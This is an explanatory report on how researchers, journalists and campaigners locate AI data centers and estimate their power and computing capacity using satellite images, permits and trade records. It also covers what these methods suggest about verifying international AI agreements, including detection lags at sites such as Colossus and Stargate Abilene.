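# Open-source tracking of AI data centers and chip flows, and what it suggests about states' ability to detect undeclared clusters

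## What do outside analysts track, and what would states need to detect?

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT on specialised processors called AI chips, which they install by the thousand in data centers. A small community of researchers, journalists and campaign groups finds these buildings and estimates how much computing power they hold. They use open-source intelligence, which is publicly available material such as commercial satellite images, permits, company statements, trade records and press reports. Some also trace the chips, because the United States restricts exports of the most capable ones to China and several other countries, and smugglers evade the restrictions.

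Most of this work serves investors, policymakers and people who live near the sites, but it also bears on arms control. If governments agreed to limit AI, each would want to know whether the others were complying, and any that cheated would try to hide their extra chips. Outside analysts already look for data centers using purchased images and public records, and their successes and failures are some of the best public evidence on how a search for hidden chips might go.

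### Chips, megawatts and H100-equivalents

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of AI data centers. It defines an AI data center as one or more neighbouring buildings that run AI chips and share a hardware owner or an operator. As a rule of thumb, the buildings are less than 10 km apart, so a whole campus counts as one data center.

Inside a data center, AI chips sit in cabinets called racks. The standard Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip. It is a little over two metres tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the processors in one such rack use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the usual figure for a rack in an ordinary data center. Designers pack the chips this tightly so that the chips can exchange data quickly.

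Densely packed AI chips produce more heat than air conditioning can remove, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the building. Outdoors, cooling towers or banks of fan-cooled chillers release it to the air. A large site therefore has a lot of machinery outside, and most of what satellite images can reveal about AI computing depends on seeing that machinery.

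Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's reference designs and typical overheads that a data center at full load needs 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs draw. By this estimate, about 41 of every 100 watts entering the site go to the GPUs, 22 to other server parts, 9 to network switches and similar equipment, and the rest to cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

Analysts distinguish IT power, which the servers and network equipment draw, from facility power, which the whole site draws. The ratio of facility to IT capacity is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 for everyone else unless there is evidence of a different value. The distinction matters when a company announces "one gigawatt" without specifying which it means. If it means facility power and the peak PUE is 1.4, the IT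 equipment gets only about 710 megawatts (MW).

A site's power alone does not determine how much computing it can do, because some chips do far more than others with the same electricity. To add up different chip models, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI training. H100e measures capacity based on data sheets, so a site rated at 100,000 H100e may be idle.

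The table shows both units for four of the largest sites, using late-2026 estimates from Epoch AI. The last column is a simple division.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | about 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | about 1,180 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | about 1,240 |
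| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | about 1,210 |

A thousand H100e per megawatt of IT power is a useful rule of thumb for new sites, but the ratio varies widely, so analysts need to know whose chips a site uses to estimate its computing capacity from its power. New Carlisle ranks first by power but only third by computing capacity because its owner, Amazon, uses its own Trainium chips. An analyst who assumed the site used Nvidia chips would overstate its capacity by about half.

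### Who does the tracking

Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it estimated that these sites held roughly 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. A year later the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, still mostly in the United States.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a policy research organisation with long experience of reading satellite images of nuclear sites. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which it published, examines two data centers, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis. The paper's author had worked on Epoch AI's database and used material collected there, so agreement between FAS and Epoch AI is weaker confirmation than it looks. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, also uses satellite images in its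 model of the industry, but it sells the model to companies and does not publish it.

Other organisations concentrate on the chips. C4ADS, a non-profit in Washington, uses customs, shipping and company records to trace illicit trade. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has estimated how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. Newspapers investigate both chip flows and data centers, and the organisations that maintain databases depend on their reporting. The *New York Times*, for example, first alerted Epoch AI to a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi.

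### The rules of 1972

States can draw on far more than this. In arms control, "national technical means" are the satellites, signals interception and other state-run systems that one country uses to monitor another from outside its territory. The phrase comes from two agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) restricted missile defences, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years.

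Both agreements contain the same three duties in nearly identical words. Each party must check compliance with the national technical means "at its disposal", in a manner consistent with international law. It may not interfere with the other party's means, or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The ban on concealment does not require changes to current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A joint commission was to take up ambiguous cases, including unintended interference.

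Neither text defines national technical means, but the statements attached to the *Interim Agreement* show what worried the negotiators. Six days before the signing, in a statement headed "Covered Facilities", the American delegation stressed that the concealment rule was especially important for the fitting out and berthing of submarines. A roof over a dock prevents satellites from counting the submarines inside. The Americans also wanted to ban land-based missiles on mobile launchers because they would be hard to verify. The Soviets refused, and the United States settled for a declaration that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The limits on land-based launchers that both sides accepted applied to fixed launchers.

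The precedent fits AI data centers better than the chips inside them. A gigawatt data center is as fixed as a missile silo and much larger, but the chips are small and movable, more like the mobile missiles that the 1972 limits left out. Copying the concealment rule word for word would not help much with the chips either, because every data center keeps its computers under a roof, and the exception for current construction practices would presumably allow this.

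### What an AI agreement would require

Proposals for AI agreements vary in what they would limit, but they pose similar problems of detection. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, name two violations that states would have to catch: unauthorised data centers, and unauthorised training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Warning should be "early", arriving before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning that a violation would very probably come to light. (They extend "national technical means" to whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence, a good deal beyond satellites and intercepts.)

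Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most careful breakdown of the task in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapting it from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They assume that states first declare which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for. Verifiers then check that the declarations are correct and complete.

Correctness concerns what a state has reported. If it declares that a cluster trained a certain model on certain data, inspectors have to establish that the cluster did so and that the model meets whatever standard the agreement sets. Completeness means that the state has left nothing out. The owner of a declared cluster may run extra, unreported work on it. Or the state may have an undeclared cluster, a group of chips that it was obliged to report and did not, either on a separate site or inside a known data center.

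Baker and colleagues point out that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a state that means to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Even perfect inspection of declared sites would be worth little if the state could run undeclared chips elsewhere without being detected.

Open-source work is mainly relevant to completeness, specifically to detecting undeclared clusters. Analysts can see cooling equipment in a satellite image and use it to model the approximate power of the computers it serves, but they cannot tell which program the computers are running. Even for well-documented American sites, Epoch AI often cannot establish which AI company is renting the computers. On correctness, outsiders can at most check roughly whether a declared site is as large as its owner reported.

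Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this evidence can contribute to verification. Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open sources among the "less robust" supplements to six main layers of verification, which range from security features built into chips to interviews with staff. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give a larger role to methods that one state can use to monitor another without its cooperation. They think these methods are of limited use for verifying rules about what computers do, but crucial for making an incomplete declaration risky. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Harack and colleagues include intelligence operations among these methods, and Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of the six main layers. Neither group would rely on satellite images alone to verify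 an agreement.

Size is the more serious difficulty. Baker and colleagues call a cluster large-scale if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even when the chips are spread over many locations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect a state breaking a ban on large training runs to divide the work among small sites. They conclude that inspectors may have to watch data centers with as few as 5,000 chips. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training spread over many sites will lose little efficiency.

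At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, a cluster of 5,000 H100e needs only about 4 MW of IT power. The Federation of American Scientists mainly studied sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, since smaller ones may occupy existing buildings that don't look distinctive from above. Enforcing a threshold of 5,000 chips would thus depend on finding sites less than a tenth as large as those the satellite analysts mostly study. Baker and colleagues also mention a much higher threshold, in the hundreds of thousands of chips, reasoning that the most advanced AI projects were already near that scale in early 2025. A single site of 100,000 H100e would need about 85 MW, which is within the analysts' range. Whether their tracking record is reassuring or nearly irrelevant therefore depends on the threshold negotiators choose.

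Because small sites are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on discovering secret data centers. Few companies make advanced chips, and a chip that is no longer with its recorded owner is a warning sign wherever it ends up. Tracing smuggled chips and searching for buildings are therefore both ways to detect undeclared computing power.

### Judging the record

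These requirements suggest three ways to judge a tracking effort. Reliable warning depends on the share of existing sites or smuggled chips that observers have found. Early warning depends on how soon they found them after land clearing began or the chips started running. The accuracy of their estimates of power and computing capacity also matters, because an agreement would set its limits by size.

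Scores on all three come from an easier search than the one states would face. Most owners of large AI data centers publicize them to impress investors and customers. They also file permits because local law requires it, and sometimes post construction news on social media. Epoch AI finds its sites largely through such announcements, news reports, other databases and its own earlier work. It usually turns to satellite images afterwards, to pinpoint a site and measure what is there. It acknowledges that some data centers will be too obscure to leave any of these leads. A government building in secret would try to suppress them, so success at confirming advertised sites is weak evidence of the chance of finding an unadvertised one.

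Analysts can check their dates and estimates only for sites that somebody has already identified, so a data center that everyone missed never counts as an error, and their record looks better than it is. A missed site shows up, if at all, in the gap between the chips manufacturers have sold and the chips anyone can locate, but much of that gap is chips in ordinary commercial sites that nobody has catalogued yet. The open-source record also tends to understate what states can detect, because intelligence agencies have sensors, intercepts and informants that no newspaper or research group can match.

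## How is an AI data center found and identified?

Epoch AI publishes its search procedure, so its work is the easiest to follow. Its analysts start with a tip, narrow the location to a town or county, look for the site in satellite images, and use permits and other documents to establish what they can't determine from the images.

### From a tip to a place

Tips come from news reports, company announcements and, in some cases, an older Epoch AI catalogue of more than 500 GPU clusters, which Epoch compiled mainly from company disclosures and press reports. That catalogue already listed OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The data company Aterio reported another Texas site, Goodnight. The newer database gives priority to the largest sites, with a lower size threshold outside the United States. It leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and includes planned sites only after construction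 has started.

When a tip gives only a city or county, Epoch AI's analysts sometimes search the area by eye, using Google Earth and images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission. Sentinel-2 images are free and frequent, but each pixel is ten metres across. That is enough to show bare earth where there used to be a field and, some months later, the outline of a large roof. Commercial images are far sharper, but the Federation of American Scientists puts their price at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, covering a county of 2,000 square kilometres once would cost $30,000, so it makes sense to pick out a few candidate plots in the free images first.

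Cleared land is a good clue only where builders start on open ground. Janosov used Sentinel-2 images to identify what the 42 largest American data centers replaced, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*. Of the sites, 45% had been mainly cropland, but 40% had been mainly developed land. Earthworks are less noticeable in an industrial district, and a company that moves into an existing building may not clear any land.

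Once the analysts have a candidate, they buy a high-resolution image of it from a vendor such as Airbus or Vantor, or pay for a satellite to take a new one. The cooling tower fans at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 metres across, which is smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel but 11 pixels wide in an image with 50 cm pixels and about 18 wide at 30 cm. If Epoch AI finds nothing in the images, it goes back to text and uses AI tools to search for a more precise address, often in a permit.

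### Telling a data center from a warehouse

The main hall of a large data center is a big, flat-roofed building, often white or pale, and so are many warehouses. The Federation of American Scientists suggests looking along the building's edges. If there are only trucks and loading areas there, it is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for three things that warehouses and factories do not usually have together: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. The table combines the two organisations' guidance.

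| What to look for | Appearance from above | Pixel size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Cleared ground, then large new roofs | 10 m |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with large round fan openings, on the roof or beside the building | 50 cm |
| Air-cooled chillers | Box-shaped units with many small fans on top | 30 cm or less to count the fans |
| Backup generators | Narrow rectangles without fans, in even rows beside the building | 50 cm |
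| Substation | Grey slab with transformers, steel frames and cables | 50 cm |

Analysts focus most on cooling equipment because it also helps them estimate a site's power, as Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. But some sites show little of it. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says such a building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power in the same space. Water-cooled chillers are also hard to see because they are usually indoors, though their cooling towers may be visible.

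Generators are easier to recognise because they are distinctively evenly spaced and have no fans. They too can be hidden from view. At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, they stand in an enclosure, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A row of generators can also be running a site rather than providing backup. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* describes how reporters in New Jersey found more than 60 generators, each the size of a tractor-trailer, powering a partly built data center.

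Substations vary most from country to country. American ones are normally outdoors. In China, a rectangular building often covers the substation, although Epoch AI notes that the cables leaving it remain visible. In the United Arab Emirates, operators may put substations indoors to protect them from the heat. A site that generates its own power so that it can open sooner may have no substation at first.

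A substation next to a data center may also serve other customers. Images of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis show three substations around the main building. The local utility had marked two of them on a published Google Earth image. It later explained that one was an existing substation supplying only 8 MW to the site, while a new one supplied 142 MW. The Federation of American Scientists could interpret the images with some confidence because the utility had labelled part of the site.

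This evidence identifies a data center, but not necessarily an AI data center. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish the two. They think even telling data centers from other industrial buildings may be difficult, and that cooling is the most likely way to do it. Epoch AI is more optimistic about large modern sites, because AI chips need so much more cooling than ordinary servers. For that reason, it treats two of the three zones at the Huawei site as AI facilities and leaves out the third. This method would be less reliable for a building that mixed a modest number of AI chips with ordinary servers, because the difference in cooling would be smaller.

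### Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi

Epoch AI illustrates the whole procedure with Amazon sites in Mississippi. Its analysts had read in the *New York Times* that some of Amazon's data centers were in Madison County. They searched a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a wide area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they saw several long buildings that could have been data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon data center that the analysts had already identified in Indiana, so Epoch AI counted the site as a confirmed discovery.

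Amazon's plan to spend $10 billion on two campuses in the county was public by January 2024. GlobeSt's *Amazon will invest $10B in Mississippi data centers* (2024) reported that they would be built in two industrial parks in the Canton area. The commercial database Baxtel lists one campus at the Madison County Mega Site, outside Canton, and the other in Ridgeland, west of Tougaloo College. A text search could have found both sites without anyone scanning the county. The satellite work established which buildings were Amazon's and how far construction had progressed.

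According to Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, land clearing began at the site on 2 October 2023. In March 2025 contractors were still installing generators and chillers on the first five buildings, which Epoch AI estimates were running by late June with a capacity of 284 MW of IT power. At the second campus, clearing began in February 2024 and four buildings were operating by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland*. Both records list the type of cooling as "unknown", a recurring difficulty with Amazon's designs. The backup generators are much clearer, and the Federation of American Scientists uses the Mega Site to show what a row of them looks like.

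The match with Indiana settled the question, and it depended on Amazon reusing a design. Large cloud companies do this to save time and money, so each site analysts identify makes the same company's next one easier to recognise. A single secret government facility would have no earlier example for comparison, unless it copied a commercial design.

### What permits and other records add

Permits can show what builders plan to construct before any work is visible in satellite images. In the United States, a data center typically needs building, water and air-quality permits, and many local governments post the documents online.

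Air permits are especially useful because almost every data center has diesel backup generators, which pollute. The permit normally gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. In Virginia, according to Sierra Club's *Amazon's Secret Coal Plant in Northern Virginia* (2026), most permits cover dozens of generators per data center, with an average capacity of 2.5 MW. Forty would provide 100 MW. Operators often buy enough backup power to run the whole site, so the total gives a rough idea of its size. However, Epoch AI warns that backup capacity can be much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Permit applications can also include blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the planned number of buildings.

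Tax, grid and company records also contain information about data centers. Crusoe, which is developing both Abilene and Goodnight, signed a tax abatement agreement for Goodnight that Epoch AI uses as a source. MISO, which runs the power grid across much of the central United States, published information in 2024 on large new electricity users, many of them data centers. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave Abilene's power capacity and number of GPUs.

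Where the rules are strict enough, an analyst can use a permit register to survey a whole area without a tip about any particular site. The Sierra Club did this in Virginia and counted three dozen sources of data center emissions in the unincorporated area of Sterling alone. In Oregon, a reporter studied 14 large Amazon data centers along a 30-mile stretch of the Columbia River. Each needs an air permit from the same state agency (OPB, *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*, 2026). Searching permits this way is more systematic than using images case by case, at least where owners obey the law and the agency publishes its files.

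Permitting rules differ even within the United States. At least 38 data centers in Texas have received minor air permits since 2024, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*. Developers in Abilene used such permits for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. They could install this equipment with little or no public notice, The Texas Tribune reported. Someone who knows to look for the permit documents can learn a lot from them, but the process gives outsiders little warning.

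Owners also install equipment without permits. Floodlight documented the unpermitted generators in New Jersey by flying a drone with a thermal camera over the site. At Colossus, aerial photographs in the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permission for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A search of the permit files would have missed most of that equipment. In both cases, though, the campaigners and reporters already knew where the data center was.

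The paper trail is generally thinner outside the United States. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched news articles, government announcements and industry reports for data center projects there. They ran the same query for each of 193 countries through an AI search tool, followed up with Google and trade databases when the results were unclear, and checked every entry by hand. By late 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, but they could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. They also warn that some governments deliberately under-report sensitive projects, which leaves gaps in the data, especially for China.

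That is still an impressive result for a search that did not depend on satellite images, though the search was more likely to find projects that someone wanted to announce.

### Why the owner may be known and the user not

Permits and tax agreements name the company that builds or owns a site, and a distinctive building design can point to the same company. But the AI developer using the computers may be a tenant. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the contracts for individual sites are often secret. A new tenant can also start using the computers without changing the outside of the building.

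The companies' roles at Abilene are unusually clear to outsiders because the companies have publicised the project. Crusoe develops the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI is confident that Amazon owns the chips at the two Mississippi campuses, but it marks Anthropic as a "speculative" user. It thinks the campuses are probably part of Project Rainier, a collaboration between Amazon and Anthropic.

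The owner of the chips is sometimes uncertain too, because one company can own the building and another the computers inside. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 30 October 2026 the group changed the presumed chip owner at a site in Ulanqab, China, from the data center company VNET to ByteDance. A wrong guess about the chips' owner can also distort the estimate of a site's size. The same day, Epoch named Meta as the likely owner and user of the chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and cut the site's projected capacity from about 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

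An agreement that required the owners of large sites to declare them would be easier to check from outside than one that limited how much computing power a particular developer could use.

### Where the finds began

Epoch AI explains how it first came across a site in four cases. Text provided the first lead to Abilene, Goodnight and the Mississippi campuses. In the fourth case, analysts were searching images of a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center when they noticed Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. They were examining the park only because they knew Meta was building there. None of the four finds came from a blind search, in which analysts scan territory with no prior reason to expect a data center.

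The four examples were chosen to explain a method and are not a representative sample of the whole database. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also describes the project as a whole as drawing its candidates from public sources and earlier research. It adds that Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities and that both kinds of search could find more if applied comprehensively.

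Epoch AI has not described a systematic blind search, so its record gives little evidence of how well one would work. It says it is expanding its use of satellite images to catch sites that the news has missed. The New Albany find is mildly encouraging, because analysts recognised data centers they weren't looking for once they had a sharp image of the right few square kilometres. For large sites of a familiar design, knowing where to look may be harder than recognising the data center.

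The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is more pessimistic. It judges that optical satellite images are good for tracking construction but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Recent images are expensive and harder to get than old ones, and a finished data center changes very little from month to month. Even a very large hall may look too generic to pick out without a known location. Sites are also hard to recognize at the start of construction. In FAS's study of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, an image from May 2024, before the owner had announced the project, shows some storage units and two fenced yards. An analyst who did not know about the project would have had no reason to connect them with AI.

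Software could in principle find data centers in satellite images. In *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, Buskirk (2016) trained and tested image classifiers on 79 scenes from the American satellite Landsat 8. A decade later, the Federation of American Scientists still described automated detection as mainly conceptual, because it would need many training images and because data centers are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings.

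The cost of fresh images would matter less to a government with its own satellites. But finished sites don't change visibly, which would be a problem for anyone relying on optical images, so an unannounced data center is probably easiest to notice during construction.

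## How soon has new construction been noticed?

Spotting a data center during construction is useful only if there is still time to act before it opens. It helps to distinguish three dates: when construction first appears in archived satellite images, when someone first reported the project publicly, and when an open-source group first made its own estimate of the project's size. The warning time is the time between a report or estimate and the day the first chips start running.

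The table gives these dates for six large sites. The figures in brackets are months since work first became visible.

| Site | Work first visible | First public report | First independent size estimate | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 24 Apr 2024 | 5 Jun 2024 (1) | 26 Aug 2024, gas turbines only (4) | 11 Aug 2024 (4) |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 28 Feb 2025 | 7 Mar 2025 (under 1) | 16 Sep 2025 (7) | 19 Oct 2025 (8) |
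| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 31 May 2024 | Jan 2025 or earlier (8 at most) | 4 Nov 2025 (17) | 26 Sep 2025 (16) |
| Madison County Mega Site, Mississippi | 2 Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 or earlier (4 at most) | About Nov 2025 (25) | 23 Jun 2025 (21) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 9 Feb 2024 | Unknown | 4 Nov 2025 (21) | About Apr 2025 (14) |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 9 Jun 2025 | May 2025 (before work began) | Nov 2025 (5) | Projected for Dec 2026 (18) |

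At four of the six sites, the first independent size estimate came after the first chips were running. The delay was two weeks at Colossus 1 and about seven months at New Carlisle. SemiAnalysis's paying clients may have had some figures sooner.

Epoch AI only opened its database in November 2025, when Abilene, Madison County and New Carlisle were already running, so the long lags at those sites don't show that they were hard to measure. Colossus 2 and Stargate UAE are more recent and give a better idea of what analysts can do. SemiAnalysis published its assessment of Colossus 2 about a month before the site opened (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2*). Epoch AI (2025) located and analysed Stargate UAE about a year before its projected opening.

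The public reports came much faster, but most came from the owners or their partners. The local chamber of commerce announced both Colossus sites, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Baxtel dates OpenAI's announcement of the Stargate project to January 2025, though someone may have reported the Abilene construction earlier. Stargate UAE became public a week after President Trump brokered the deal behind it, according to Merit Street Media's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Builders had not yet cleared any land.

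### Dating a site after the fact

The dates in the first column look precise because analysts worked them out after learning where each data center was. They can go back through the free Sentinel-2 images to the last one that shows an untouched field. This tells them when a satellite first recorded the work, but not when an analyst would have recognised it as a data center. The record in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* starts in May 2024, when land was being cleared for the first two buildings and the plot was one of many patches of bare earth in Texas.

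The start of construction also depends partly on how it is defined. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start at New Carlisle to September 2024, while Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates land clearing to February of that year. Analysts searching images could therefore have found the site seven months before the reported start, if they had known that this cleared land mattered. A fair test of early detection would need alerts that analysts recorded at the time, including false alarms.

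The dates of first operation are estimates too. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place. It used roughly this method to estimate June 2025 for Madison County, and an image from October showed that all five buildings had cooling and generators.

At Abilene, the analysts also looked at the car parks. In late September 2025 there were neat rows of cars beside Building 1, but trucks and construction equipment around Building 2. Judging by appearance when a building starts running can still be wrong by a couple of months. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but a statement from Oracle in late April suggested that they were not running, and Epoch AI now puts their start in late May.

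A data center's capacity can be reported before its computers are running, as happened with Colossus 2. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cited SemiAnalysis as finding 200 MW already "up and running" there in September 2025. An image from 8 September shows 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. But contractors had not fully connected the gas turbines that would power the site, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster to October.

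### How much warning construction gives

When Epoch AI opened its database, it reported that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power. Those figures overstate the time available for detection because large data centers open in stages. The five operating sites in the table had their first chips running 4 to 21 months after construction began.

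The one-year minimum was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, but the project fell behind schedule. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 490 MW of IT power in early April 2026 and 946 MW in mid-June. With a peak PUE of 1.4, it needed about 714 MW of IT power to reach a gigawatt of facility power, so it probably passed that mark 13 to 16 months after land clearing. That is still very fast for a site of this size.

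Subtracting each lag from the construction time gives the amount of warning outsiders had. Counting from the first public report, they had about 2 months at Colossus 1, 7 at Colossus 2, roughly 8 or more at Abilene and about 17 at Madison County. However, those reports relied on announcements that a government building in secret would not make.

If analysts had instead needed five months from the first visible work, as they did at Stargate UAE, they would have had about 16 months' warning at Madison County, 11 at Abilene and less than 3 at Colossus 2. They would have been more than a month too late at Colossus 1. Even five months is probably optimistic for a secret site, because Stargate UAE was a famous project. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) included a photograph of the construction from the Emirati state news agency a month before Epoch AI located the site.

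Colossus 1 left so little time partly because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not have to put up a building. It moved into a former Electrolux factory in an industrial part of Memphis, so an analyst looking for a cleared field and a new roof would have seen neither. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction from a new road on the site. The first chips, equivalent to 25,000 H100s, were running an estimated 109 days later, and the site reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s three weeks after that. The whole project took less time than Epoch AI's standard allowance for fitting out a building whose roof is already complete.

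xAI also saved time by bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for the electricity grid. The site did not connect to its new 150 MW substation until 1 May 2025, according to Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). That was almost nine months after the first chips started.

Colossus 2 also used gas turbines and an existing building, and opened in half the time Abilene took. Because xAI built both Memphis sites, it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from reusing buildings and how much from the company's unusual haste. Converting a building removes some of the best early signs, but the site still needs power and cooling. At Colossus 1, the turbines stood outdoors where people could count them.

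### Counting the gas turbines at Colossus

Outsiders found undeclared turbines at xAI's known site in Memphis, and the case is well documented. The company's arrival surprised much of the city, and ProPublica reports that some elected officials learned of it from the news. Residents soon noticed rows of turbines. In July 2024 the press identified some of them as 2.5 MW units, apparently from satellite images that an X user had posted. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which was working with local campaigners, asked the county for its permit records. On 1 August a county lawyer replied that there were no construction or operating permit applications for the address.

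Later that month, Pearson, Adams and colleagues (2024) made their case to the Shelby County Health Department, which regulates local air pollution, in *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*. The campaigners had counted at least 18 turbines in images from a subscription to the satellite company Planet. Four were 16 MW machines whose make and model were visible from the edge of the property. If the other 14 were indeed 2.5 MW units, the total capacity was about 100 MW.

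In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. On 31 March campaigners photographed the site from an aircraft with help from the organisation SouthWings and counted 35. Together they could generate 422 MW, about as much as a gas power plant in nearby Brownsville, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025).

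The photographs did not show how many turbines were running. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were. The campaigners arranged another flight, with a thermal camera, and the images from 24 April showed more than 30 running.

The Federation of American Scientists mistakenly says that xAI, which had 35 turbines, received permission for 15 in 2024. In April 2025 xAI had no air permit for any of them. Its application for 15 was still pending, and the Health Department approved it on 2 July.

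xAI and the campaigners disagreed about whether the temporary turbines needed a permit at all. The company said that they complied with "all applicable laws", as Sainz (2025) reported in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*. Officials said an exemption allowed them to run for up to 364 days. The Health Department relied on a rule for "nonroad engines", which NAACP, the civil rights organisation, says typically means things like construction equipment. The campaigners argued that the rule excludes any engine already subject to federal emission standards for new sources. Those standards apply to turbines above a certain heat input, and the four large ones exceeded it about fifteenfold.

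In December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 to dismiss the campaigners' appeal. xAI's lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud", Tri-State Defender reported, and the department's lawyer said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had advised that the turbines needed no permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center says the board found the appeal moot, so the vote did not resolve the legal question. A month later the EPA revised its rules and, in a passage quoted by the NAACP, wrote that it had historically treated even portable turbines "as stationary sources", which supports the campaigners' reading.

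xAI had removed the extra turbines by then. The campaigners' timeline puts the removal after they threatened to sue in June 2025, but the chamber of commerce had already announced it in May, when the site joined the grid. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from that October. This agrees with Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026), issued the following April, which records a request to reduce the permitted number from 15 to 12. The applicant is CTC Property LLC, and the notice does not mention xAI, so anyone searching for the company's name would have missed it. The street address is the same as in the campaigners' first records request.

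The gap between the counts may worry a treaty inspector most. These campaigners knew the address, had access to satellite images and were highly motivated, but they reported at least 18 turbines in August 2024 and did not report the other 17 until April 2025. Chips are also much harder to count than turbines because they are indoors. An inspector might be able to detect extra chips in a declared building only through the additional power and cooling they needed.

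### Images, money and attention

Satellites pass over often enough to catch a project that takes months. Free images are available roughly every three days, although clouds can obscure the ground. The sharp images that analysts need to count turbines or chillers are much less regular. Epoch AI lists five for Abilene, three for Madison County and one for Stargate UAE, from 16 November 2025. Its projection that the first 200 MW there would start running on 1 December 2026 therefore relies on an image taken more than a year before that date and on a comparison with another Emirati data center, in Ajman. Other public sources may not provide the missing detail. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE*, for example, restricts access to the exact location because of the region's geopolitical situation.

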